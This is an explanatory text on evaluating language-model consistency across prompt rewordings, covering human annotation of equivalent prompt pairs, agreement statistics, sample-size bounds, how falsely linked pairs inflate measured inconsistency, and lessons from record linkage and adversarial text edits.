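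A solver can also find constraints that involve more than two prompts. Huntsman and colleagues give three statements as an example: "The earth is flat", "The earth has a blue sky" and "Flat planets have red skies". If a planet's sky has only one colour, any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A judge that checks one pair at a time would miss this.

The proof covers only the formulas. The evaluator assumed, by writing a single x, that the meeting takes place and that the bank sets one rate there. If the English prompts allow other possibilities, the proof is still valid but may not apply to them. Many prompts, such as a request to assess whether the bank's policy is too strict, have no agreed formula.

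## Checking pairs with human annotators

A proof can show whether two prompts are equivalent only if someone can write them as formulas. For other prompts, human annotators usually make the final decision, and evaluators also use human labels to score classifiers and model judges. Those labels depend on the question the annotators answered, and two reasonable questions can produce opposite labels for the same pair.

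### What to ask

Many people would say that A, "Will the central bank raise its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting?", and E, "Will the central bank raise its policy rate by the end of June 2027?", mean the same, because both seem to be about a rise in June and either would do in conversation. If an evaluator instead asks whether the two questions must have the same correct answer in every possible case, annotators have to look for a case where the answers differ. They can easily find one, such as a rise in April followed by no change in June.

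Existing datasets often use a looser standard than logical equivalence. Researchers train and test paraphrasing systems on question pairs from the website Quora, but *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models* (2020) points out that the labels mark duplicates, and two questions on one topic can count as duplicates without being equivalent. In *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) deliberately use a looser standard called "label-preserving" paraphrase. One of their problems asks whether a piece of evidence makes it more likely that a man at a checkout is smiling. They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount" because both sentences support the guess equally well. The sentences aren't logically equivalent, though, since a man can get a discount without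 a coupon. They also tried to automate the check with NLI models but found them too strict for this purpose.

For a consistency test, the evaluator can ask about each direction separately:

| Question to the annotator | Correct answer for A and E |
|---|---|
| If the answer to A is yes, must the answer to E be yes? | Yes |
| If the answer to E is yes, must the answer to A be yes? | No, the bank could raise its rate in April and hold in June |
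| Can both answers be yes? | Yes |

A pair is equivalent if the annotator answers yes in both of the first two rows and neither question can become void. If only one of those answers is yes, the pair is an entailment pair, which a single "same or different?" question would not identify. The third row identifies pairs that exclude each other, such as A and D.

Annotators also need the full resolution rules and a list of the assumptions they may make, for example that the bank meets only once in June, or they will supply their own. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile, written by a language model, of one person who rated how close pairs of questions were in meaning. According to the profile, this annotator used only the text, never outside knowledge, and treated a difference like "UK" versus "global" as decisive. Someone else might assume that both questions were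 about the UK and call them the same. The two would disagree because they made different assumptions, not because either was careless.

Annotators need a way to say that a pair is unclear. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 inference items and offered an "I don't know" option, which the annotators used 331 times. Without that option, annotators guess, and their guesses look like any other label. It also helps to ask why a pair is unclear. If the wording has two readings, the evaluator should rewrite the prompt. If the annotator lacks the necessary knowledge, such as how central banks work, the evaluator should send the pair to someone who has it.

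### How researchers have audited paraphrases

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, an early paraphrase set built largely by hand to test whether models state facts consistently. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "premiered on" and "originally aired on" both link a television series to its channel. The team took patterns from two earlier collections, searched Wikipedia for more, and wrote others. Two further experts then reviewed every pattern, made corrections, and dropped those they could not agree on.

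To check the result, graduate students judged 156 pairs that were supposed to be paraphrases and 61 controls that were not, with one answer per pair. They agreed with the expected label on 95.5% of the supposed paraphrases (about 149 of 156) and 98.3% of the controls (about 60 of 61). If the 156 pairs were a random sample, seven rejections would be compatible with a true share of bad pairs between about 2% and 9%.

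Two features of the design probably inflated the agreement. Elazar and colleagues asked the students to redo any answer that differed from the expected label, to fix slips. Nobody rechecked the answers that matched, so this procedure could correct wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. The controls were also easy, because each one combined patterns from two different relations. Telling "was born in" from "works for" is much easier than telling "by June 30" from "before June 30". Elazar and colleagues also wanted only "quasi-paraphrases", a deliberately looser standard than logical equivalence.

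Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, later found that some subjects in ParaRel had more than one correct answer, a fault that comparing patterns could not reveal. The data listed both Sony and Nintendo as makers of the SNES-CD, a games console. A model that named Sony in one wording and Nintendo in another would be right both times and still count as inconsistent. For the relation "official language", 280 of 900 entries were duplicates of this kind. They removed that relation and all other duplicates, which cut the set from 23,097 entries to 21,830. An annotator should therefore see prompts with the names filled in, as well as the patterns behind them.

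Translating prompts can also change their meaning. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) machine-translated the ParaRel patterns into other languages. Each reviewer then judged a random half of the patterns in one language and could correct them.

The largest recent audit of this kind is in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which used benchmark questions reworded by a language model. Other language models and a bidirectional entailment test filtered the rewordings, and people then judged 1,072 pairs. The annotators answered yes or no to whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing", meaning that either could replace the other without changing the desired answer. Their answers matched the filter's decision on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

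In July, a few months before that paper, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had published *Same Question, Different Answers*, which reports about 1,250 annotated pairs and agreement of 92% to 98%. The two papers look like two audits, but the counts match:

| Benchmark | Annotated pairs | Agreement, earlier paper | Agreement, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
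| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 232 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 380 | 92.4% | 97.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 180 | 94.6% | Not included |

The earlier paper reports about 97.7% for GSM8K under a stricter filter. The two papers almost certainly use the same annotations, so they count as one piece of evidence. Together, the later percentages imply about 28 disagreements in 1,072 pairs. This count is approximate because none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of pairs, and they may be averages over annotators.

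As Faghih and colleagues say, these percentages measure agreement between people and the filter. They divided the pairs among five annotators and collected one judgement per pair, so the audit can't show how often two people would agree. The percentages would also be high if the annotators and the filter were both lenient.

The figures are also hard to convert into link precision, p. Agreement would estimate p directly only if the filter had accepted every pair in the sample. The later paper describes the audit as a check of retained rewordings, which suggests that it had, but agreement on GSM8K rose when the filter became stricter, while the number of pairs stayed at 380. The simplest explanation is that the stricter filter now rejects some of those pairs, which the annotators had also rejected. In that case, the percentage combines correct acceptances with correct rejections, and p can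 be calculated only from the separate counts.

### Agreement beyond chance

To learn whether people agree with each other, an evaluator has to give some pairs to at least two of them. The raw share of matching answers is easy to read but flatters annotators who nearly always give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person kept their own share of yeses and noes but handed them out at random. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

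Kappa still depends on which pairs are in the sample. Suppose two annotators always agree on obvious pairs, but each labels 40 hard pairs essentially at random. On those 40, they both say "equivalent" 10 times, both say "not equivalent" 10 times, and disagree 20 times.

| Sample | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 hard pairs alone | 50% | 0 |
| 40 hard pairs and 960 obviously unrelated pairs | 98% | 0.49 |
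| 40 hard, 560 obviously unrelated and 400 obviously equivalent pairs | 98% | 0.96 |

The annotators are equally bad at hard pairs in all three rows, but in the last row their kappa would count as almost perfect. Gebele and Matthes's first validation sample of prediction-market contracts resembled the second row, since nearly all of its 1,000 pairs were unrelated. An evaluator who wants to know how well annotators judge pairs like A and E has to collect a set of near misses and report agreement on it separately.

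Kappa can also understate agreement. Suppose two people check 100 pairs that a good filter has accepted, and each rejects two, with no overlap. They agree on 96 pairs. Because each accepts 98% of the pairs, chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. For this reason, *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) reports a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, for a review of 30 questions by three people with medical training. For two labels and two annotators, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of pairs the annotators accept. In the example, AC1 is 0.96.

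Neither −0.02 nor 0.96 summarizes the annotators' judgments well. Only one annotator flagged each of the four disputed pairs, which matters a great deal if their job is to find bad pairs. An evaluator can avoid the problem by publishing the counts: 96 pairs that both accepted, none that both rejected, and four on which they differed.

Agreement also tends to fall as the judgment gets more specific. In *EgoSPARK* (2026), a dataset of questions about causes and effects in first-person video, one annotator checked each question and two more rechecked 62 of them. All three agreed on whether to keep, edit or remove the question in 90.3% of those cases. When two annotators had to decide whether one event depended on another, and if so, how, they agreed on only 70.8% of 120 event pairs. Deciding whether a link holds between two prompts is more like the second task.

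The kappas for paraphrases are fairly high, but they measure agreement on looser criteria than logical equivalence. In Srikanth and colleagues' study, four people judged whether each of the same 100 paraphrases was label-preserving and reached a kappa of 0.81. Raj and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 among three volunteers, who compared 903 pairs of answers, not the questions that prompted them.

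### When annotators disagree

If annotators disagree about a pair, one of them may have made a mistake, or the pair may allow more than one reading. Research on natural language inference helps because its annotators answer nearly the same question.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected 50 judgements on each of nearly 500 inference items. Very often, the disagreement persisted when they added judgements or changed how much context people saw. If it had come from random mistakes about one right answer, more judgements would have produced an increasingly clear majority.

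Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, went further and collected 100 labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. For the part that concerns ordinary inference, they chose 3,113 items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Two of them show how different a 3–2 vote can turn out to be:

- One item asks whether a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators said that this follows. Of the 100 new ones, 93 said that it doesn't.
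- Another asks whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The first five again voted 3–2 that it follows, and the next 100 split 50–50.

In the first case, the small panel was unrepresentative by chance, and more votes corrected the label. In the second, more votes won't settle the label because people read "falling to safety" differently. The majority label changed for 25% of the items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. These items were already contentious, so the rates don't apply to all inference items, but they show that a 3–2 vote is weak evidence for a label.

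Collecting a hundred votes per pair is too expensive for most evaluators, and votes alone don't show why annotators disagree. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a cheaper method with four annotators. In the first round, each annotator labelled an item and wrote a one-sentence reason. At least a month later, the same four saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it then rejected their own reasons. By that test, 129 of the 878 different labels in the dataset (15%) were errors.

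In one item, the text says that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the question is whether preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators used all three labels. The annotator who chose "contradiction" wrote that the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected that reasoning, presumably because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. "Neutral" was the only label that was not eventually rejected. Questions containing "at least" or "no more than" can lead annotators to make the same mistake.

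Removing the self-rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing the labels that most of the other annotators rejected raised it to 0.69 instead, partly because this method discards the labels people disagree about. Even then, the items kept an average of 1.28 labels each. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to distinguish items that are hard for everyone from annotators who are consistently stricter than others. A statistical model can separate the two because the annotators judged the items twice.

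Words like "not", "every", "most" and "only" change what follows from a sentence, but they may not help evaluators much in predicting which pairs people will disagree about. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on the 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Hypotheses with such words attracted slightly more disagreement, though errors in the program that tagged the words could account for most of the difference. Features of this kind explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in disagreement between items. When used to pick out the more contentious half of the items, they scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If forecasting questions behave like these items, having people review only the pairs that contain "not" or "at least" would save work but miss most of the contentious pairs. The words may matter more elsewhere, because Choi's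 sample contains only items that were contentious to begin with.

Majority vote also shouldn't settle splits over strict equivalence, because one possible case with different correct answers is enough to show that two prompts aren't equivalent. If four of five annotators call A and E equivalent but the fifth describes a rise in April with no change in June, the fifth is right. Annotators who answer "no" should therefore describe such a case, and the others should check whether the stated assumptions allow it. If they do, the pair is not equivalent; otherwise, the objection fails.

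If the annotators can't agree whether the case counts, the prompt is probably ambiguous. E may be the cause, since it has the two readings described earlier. The evaluator should then reword the prompt or leave the pair out of the main score, because forcing a label would make the model's score reflect the annotators' uncertainty.

### Which pairs to check, and how many

Evaluators often check only the pairs that their system accepted. This lets them estimate link precision but not link recall, r, because every missed link is among the rejected pairs.

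Take the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, of which the system linked 180 and rejected 820. Suppose that annotators check 100 random pairs from each group and find 83 true pairs among the accepted ones and 6 among the rejected ones. Precision is then about 0.83, and recall is about

r = (0.83 × 180) / (0.83 × 180 + 0.06 × 820) = 149 / (149 + 49) = 0.75.

The recall estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the evaluator multiplies the sampled share by all 820 rejected pairs, which magnifies small errors. Six in 100 is compatible with a true share between about 3% and 12%, so there could be from 23 to 102 missed links, and recall could be from 0.87 down to 0.59.

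The same arithmetic limits what a clean audit of accepted pairs can establish. Suppose that annotators check 300 randomly chosen accepted pairs and find no false links. If the true rate of false links is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If annotators check 300 pairs and find no false links, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the false-link rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would still produce a clean sample about one time in twenty. For n clean pairs, the upper limit is about 3/n, which gives 3% for 100 pairs and 0.3% for 1,000. One false link in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

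When the pool of rejected pairs is large, finding no missed links in a sample of 300 is little reassurance. If the system rejected a million pairs, the miss rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 missed links, perhaps many more than the links it made. The evaluator can instead divide the rejected pairs into groups and check more of those where missed links are likely, such as pairs just below the threshold or pairs on which two matchers disagree. To estimate the overall miss rate, the evaluator must then weight each group by the number of rejected pairs it contains, not the number checked.

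Choi checked the tagging program on 150 sentences from the largest class of its output and 150 from the three smaller classes, including every sentence in the smallest. Of the 150 sentences the program put in the largest class, 149 belonged there, and Choi gives an interval of 96.5% to 99.9%. The program was right on 136 of the 150 sentences from the smaller classes, or 90.7%, but weighting by class size lowers this to 88.8%.

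These calculations assume that the sampled pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of one badly written question may all fail for the same reason, so 300 pairs built from 30 questions give an evaluator less information than 300 pairs from 300 questions. It's safer to sample questions first and then one or two pairs from each.

They also assume that the annotators are right. Nie and colleagues screened their crowd workers with a test that about 40% failed, then hid items with known answers among the real ones and blocked anyone who got too many wrong. The remaining workers averaged only about 92% on these hidden items, which earlier annotators had labelled almost unanimously. An annotator with a 5% error rate would reject about 15 of 300 good pairs, and the evaluator would report 5% false links when there were none. If annotators instead overlook one false link in five, finding none in a sample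 of 300 only rules out rates above about 1.25%.

A second person should therefore label every rejected pair and a random share of the accepted ones, without knowing the first person's labels. Rechecking only the rejections would repeat the bias in the ParaRel audit. Annotators should not see the filter's decision or the tested model's answers, since a surprising pair of answers could make two prompts look more different than they are. A lone annotator can at least label some of the pairs twice. Choi relabelled 60 sentences after three days or more, with a kappa of 0.93 between the two rounds, but a person who misunderstands the task may well make the same mistakes both times.

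## How false links inflate measured inconsistency

An audit can rarely show that a set of linked pairs contains no false links. Even if 300 checked pairs contain no mistakes, the false-link rate could still be nearly 1%, and about 5% of the pairs that Chen and Besenk's NLI filter accepted were false links. Rates this low can still matter, depending on how consistent the model is and how often it breaks the constraint on the falsely linked pairs.

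### How the error enters the score

Take a set of n linked pairs. A share p of them are correct links, and the model's answers break the constraint on a share d_E of those, which makes p·d_E·n violations. The other (1 − p)·n pairs are false links. If the answers break the constraint on a share d_N of them, they add (1 − p)·d_N·n violations. Dividing the total by n gives measured inconsistency:

D = p·d_E + (1 − p)·d_N.

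The evaluator wants to know d_E, the violation rate on the true pairs. Subtracting it from D gives the bias:

D − d_E = (1 − p)(d_N − d_E).

The formula only counts violations, so it holds for any set of pairs, whatever caused the false links. But a model that answers everything correctly can still have a high d_N, so d_N is not an error rate.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 linked pairs with a precision of 0.95, and a model with d_E = 0.05 and d_N = 0.60. The 950 correct links produce 47.5 violations on average, and the 50 false links produce 30. Measured inconsistency is therefore 7.75%, although the true rate is 5%. False links make up 5% of the pairs but cause 39% of the violations. An evaluator who reads the violations to learn what confuses the model would spend about two-fifths of that time on pairs that don't belong in the test.

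The same pairs mislead more as models improve. In this table, p stays at 0.95 and d_N at 0.60:

| True rate, d_E | Measured rate, D | Share of violations from false links |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.00% | 14% |
| 5% | 7.75% | 39% |
| 3% | 5.85% | 51% |
| 1% | 3.95% | 76% |
| 0% | 3.00% | 100% |

If a new model cuts the true inconsistency rate from 5% to 1%, the measured rate only halves. A perfectly consistent model would still score 3%. A better model may also respond to more of the differences between falsely linked prompts, which raises d_N. If d_N were 0.80 in the row for 1%, D would be 4.95%, and false links would cause 81% of the violations.

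Pairs that were good enough for an older model may therefore be too poor for a newer one. With d_E at 1% and d_N at 60%, precision must be about 99.8% for false links to cause less than a tenth of all violations. To establish that precision, annotators would have to check roughly 1,600 linked pairs and find no false links.

False links can cause violations on at most a share 1 − p of the linked pairs, where p is the precision of the links. If precision is 0.95 and a model breaks the constraint on 40% of pairs, at least 35 of those 40 percentage points are real. The problem is most serious for low inconsistency scores, which developers would most like to report.

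### When false links lower the score or change a ranking

The bias is negative when d_N is below d_E, which can happen when a model gives the same answer to different questions. For example, if the falsely linked questions ask for a yes or no about unlikely events, a model will answer "no" to nearly all of them and seldom break the constraint. If the true pairs are about events that are roughly as likely as not, the same model's answer may change with the wording. With d_E = 0.20, d_N = 0.05 and p = 0.95, D is 19.25%, slightly below the true rate of 20%. The downward bias is usually small because d_N can't fall below zero. With these values of d_E and p, false links could lower D by at most one percentage point but raise it by as much as four.

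False links can also put two models in the wrong order, even when both answer exactly the same pairs. Again with a precision of 0.95:

| Model | d_E | d_N | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 70% | 7.30% |
| Y | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |

X is more consistent than Y on the true pairs but gets the worse score because it more often gives different answers to falsely linked prompts. If the correct answers to those prompts differ, the test penalises X for telling different questions apart. X's inconsistency rate is one percentage point lower than Y's on the true pairs, which make up 95% of the total, and 30 points higher on the other 5%. With these gaps, X gets the better score only if precision is above about 96.8%.

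An even cruder model could answer based only on a question's topic, regardless of details such as dates and thresholds. It would give both prompts in each falsely linked pair the same answer, so its d_N would be zero. Even with a d_E of 7%, it would score 6.65%, the lowest of the three.

### Entailment recorded as equivalence

Many false links in a pool of real prompts are probably pairs in which one claim entails the other, because such pairs share a subject and most of their wording. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a rate rise at the June meeting and a 25% chance to a rise of at least half a point at that meeting. These forecasts are coherent, since the second claim entails the first. Treating the claims as equivalent would count the 35-point gap as inconsistency, when it is the forecaster's probability of a rise smaller than half a point.

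If the evaluator has recorded A and C as equivalent, that 35% counts as inconsistency. We can see how badly the pair fails with the trader's score from Paleka and colleagues' forecasting test. For an equivalent pair, one minus the second forecast takes the place of the forecast for the negation:

V = −2 log( √(0.60 × 0.25) + √(0.40 × 0.75) ) ≈ 0.134.

That is more than thirteen times the test's threshold of 0.01. A forecaster who gave both prompts 60% would score zero, even though those forecasts leave no chance of a quarter-point rise, the most common move a central bank makes.

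A good forecaster will fail nearly all false links of this kind, unless the cases that separate the two prompts are very unlikely. The failures also tend to be large, which matters if the evaluator reports an average score instead of the share of pairs that failed. The formula for D also applies to averages. If the true pairs average 0.010 and 5% of the links are like A and C, the overall average is about 0.016, and the false links account for 41% of it.

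### What a hand check of violations found

The rates so far are invented. Measuring real rates requires someone to read the violations and decide which are genuine. Cho and colleagues did this in the study of 36 kinds of rewriting described earlier, which used their program LLMorph.

LLMorph took 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets, which covered answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, rating the sentiment of film reviews, and naming the relation between two things in a text. The program changed each input, for example by adding spaces, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing, and gave both versions to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Hermes 2 also made the more complicated changes, and the researchers did not formally test how well it made them.

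Across 561,267 tests, an average of 18% ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rate varied much more between rewrites than between models. Some rewrites almost never produced a violation, but one produced a violation 80% of the time. It swapped the two things in a one-way relation and required the model to name the opposite relation.

The hand check, in which the researchers judged 62% of 967 violations to be genuine, took three violations from each combination of model, task and rewrite. The false alarms were mostly of two kinds, and only one of them involves false links:

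- Input errors, in which the rewrite changed the text too much or too little, are false links. One rewrite was supposed to add a harmless misspelling but turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile".
- In an answer-comparison error, the inputs were fine but the program misjudged the answers. It compared their embeddings and treated two answers as the same if their similarity was above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from two replies that both meant the answer was unknown. For relations, 24% came from texts with several right answers. Charles II, for instance, was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

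Errors in comparing answers would remain even if every pair of inputs were perfect. They did not occur in natural language inference, where the program only checks whether two labels match.

The share of violations caused by false links must therefore be smaller than the 38% that were not genuine. Link precision can't be calculated from that figure either, because Cho and colleagues read only violations, which exclude any falsely linked pairs that happened to satisfy the constraint. Estimating p and d_N would require reading a sample of the passed tests as well.

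The 62% also isn't the rate across all the violations in the study, because the sample gave every combination equal weight, whether it had produced a handful of violations or thousands. *LLMORPH* (2026), a later paper by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni on the program, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the rewrite and the task. An evaluator who uses only a few rewrites could get a rate almost anywhere in that range. The first paper lists fifteen earlier studies of language software, which reported rates from 0% to 57%.

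Cho and colleagues also compared the violations with the datasets' answer keys. In about 11% of tests, the answers broke the constraint although the model had answered the original input correctly. The researchers infer that the model probably got the rewritten input wrong, a fault the answer key alone would have missed. But some of these cases could be false links. If a rewrite changes the question, a model can answer both versions correctly and still break the constraint.

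### Rerunning a test doesn't remove false links

Keeping only the violations that recur on every rerun would discard a larger share of the genuine ones than of those caused by bad inputs. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they had read, 21% of the genuine ones failed every time, compared with 46% of those caused by bad inputs. For answer-comparison errors, the figure was between 0% and 11%.

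Keeping only the violations that recur every time would therefore remove most answer-comparison errors but make the problem of false links worse. Suppose a test produces 80 genuine violations and 20 from bad inputs. At the rates in the study, about 17 of the genuine ones and 9 of the others would remain, so the share caused by bad inputs would rise from 20% to 35%.

This makes sense because a model that distinguishes two different questions will answer them differently every time. If a model is only sensitive to wording, it may be almost evenly split between two answers and could give either one.

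The three models are old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so its 14% violation rate is a poor guide to current models. If the same inputs were used today, the bad ones would probably cause a larger share of the measured violations, because a more capable model should make fewer real errors. But a current model would also write better paraphrases than Hermes 2 did, and a current judge would count "unknown" and "the text doesn't say" as the same answer.

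### Mismatched records and response error

The statisticians Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan studied this problem in 1965 in connection with response error, the difference between what people report in a survey and the truth. Researchers can measure response error by comparing each answer with an official record, but if they link a person to somebody else's record, a difference between the two people looks like an error in the first person's answer.

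An invented example shows how few mismatches it takes. Suppose people misreport their savings with a standard deviation of $100, while savings vary between people with a standard deviation of $1,000. For correct links, the average squared gap between report and record is 100², or 10,000. For a report linked to a random other person's record, it is 2 × 1,000² + 100², or 2,010,000. If 1% of the links are wrong, the overall average is

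0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 2,010,000 = 30,000.

When one link in a hundred is wrong, the measured error triples. The formula is the same as the one for D, with squared gaps in place of violation rates. The effect is so large because true response error is small compared with the differences between people. Similarly, if a few pairs of different questions are wrongly treated as equivalent, they can greatly inflate the measured inconsistency of a consistent model.

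According to Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage*, the 1965 paper was the first to note that false matches also weaken the association between two variables. If researchers link some people's incomes to other people's school records, for example, education will seem to affect income less than it does. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the same effect in regression, where false links pull the estimated coefficients towards zero. Agreement between answers to equivalent prompts is also an association, so false links weaken it too, which raises the measured inconsistency.

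Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, updated the 1965 work with adjustments based on the estimated probability that each match is correct. They called their results preliminary. Later research found that such adjustments can fail when the false links differ systematically from the rest of the data. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) reports that a standard adjustment left a bias in a simulated file of 1,000 linked records. The bias shrank considerably once the researchers supplied the distribution of responses among the mismatched records.

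False links between prompts are rarely random. They come from nearly equivalent prompts, such as A and C, that got past a filter. An estimate of d_N from random pairs of unrelated questions could therefore be much too high or much too low.

*Reflections on modern methods*, a guide to this kind of bias, adds that the effect of errors depends on how they are spread across the groups being compared. Suppose a benchmark covers elections and medicine, and a model has d_E = 0.05 and d_N = 0.60 on both. If link precision is 0.99 for the medical questions but 0.85 for the election questions, which often depend on exact dates and rules, the model scores 5.6% on medicine and 13.3% on elections. It looks more than twice as inconsistent about elections, although the whole difference comes from the larger share of false links. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026), a recent study of treatment effects in linked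 data, treats the bias from false links separately from the bias that comes from analysing only the records researchers managed to link.

### Adversarial examples that changed the meaning

Research on adversarial text offers a closer precedent. An attack program edits a text until a classifier changes its prediction, and the researcher counts this as a success, assuming the edited text still has the same meaning. Each success corresponds to a consistency violation, and an edit that changes the meaning corresponds to a false link.

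Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs designed to replace words with synonyms. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the 4 that stands for "agree". In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike", so a classifier that changed its label from positive to negative was arguably right.

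The search makes the problem worse. The program tries many edits and keeps one that changes the prediction, and edits that change the meaning are especially likely to change the prediction.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by requiring replacement words and whole sentences to be much closer to the originals, and by adding a grammar checker. They used human ratings to help set the similarity thresholds. The average rating rose to about 4 on the three datasets that people rated, and the success rate across all five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The grammar checker contributed little to this drop. Switching it off on a set of short film reviews raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%.

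Some of the fall comes from rejecting good edits, as with Chen and Besenk's filters, which cut one model's rate from 17.57% to 1.71%. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, because they asked five annotators to judge samples of successful edits. On film reviews, a version of TextFooler had a success rate of 96.4%, which fell to 41.5% when they counted only edits that the annotators considered similar in meaning. On the much longer Yelp reviews, it fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so the annotators rejected about 92 of the 100 edits they saw, well above the "up to 70%" in the paper's summary.

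Morris and colleagues also found a real case of a misleading ranking. Earlier reports gave TextFooler a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, which suggested that it searched for edits better. But TextFooler also accepted less similar synonyms. When both methods followed the same rules, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, with 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones, though GeneticAttack needed far more queries to the classifier. Models X and Y were ranked wrongly on a shared set of pairs, whereas TextFooler and GeneticAttack each had their own rules for valid pairs. Comparing consistency scores from different benchmarks has the same weakness, because the benchmarks may differ in link precision.

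### A stricter filter on recent models

Filtering doesn't always cause a large fall in measured inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues' July 2026 study started with better pairs. GPT-4.1-mini reworded benchmark questions, and a program discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewording asked the same thing as the original. Each rewording also had to score at least 0.75 for entailment in both directions on an NLI classifier.

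Faghih and colleagues gave the questions to thirteen models with random sampling turned off. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points between the original wording and the rewordings, but many changes on individual questions cancelled out. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording, such as correct or incorrect, differs from the most common verdict across the wordings. GPT-4.1's rate was 13.9% on SimpleQA, 9.1% on TruthfulQA, 3.1% on GSM8K and 4.9% on MATH-500. The highest rate for any model was 23.3%.

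To find out whether bad rewordings were responsible, they repeated the analysis on GSM8K and kept a rewording only if a second judge also accepted it. The table gives the mismatch rate in percent for eight of the models:

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | GPT-5.4-mini must agree | GPT-5 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66 | 2.18 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 2.69 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 1.98 |
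| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12 | 2.69 | 2.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70 | 11.56 | 12.77 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68 | 12.62 | 13.10 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70 | 19.15 | 18.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34 | 23.14 | 22.53 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That is right for the main finding, since every model remains inconsistent and the weak models' rates barely change. But when GPT-5 had to agree, the rates of the four strongest models in the table fell by between 28% and 49%. These drops were only about one percentage point each, which is a large part of a rate like 2.66% but a small part of one like 22%. The formula predicts drops of this size if the looser set contained a few false links.

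The pattern also fits how the study scored answers. If a rewording changes a number in a problem, a strong model solves the new problem correctly, but its answer doesn't match the answer key and is scored as wrong. A weak model often fails both versions, so the change lowers its score less.

Some of the fall may occur because a second judge also rejects good rewordings, including unusual ones that models may be more likely to answer inconsistently. As the second judge, GPT-5 cut the average number of rewordings per question from 8.44 to 7.30, and GPT-5.4-mini cut it to 4.37. Yet GPT-5.4-mini lowered the inconsistency rates of the three strongest GPT models by less, so which rewordings a judge removes seems to matter more than how many.

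The counts are also small. With about 989 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's rate corresponds to about 26 mismatches before the stricter filter and 13 after. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 swap ranks under the stricter filter, but only one or two questions separate them before and after, too few to show that false links caused the swap.

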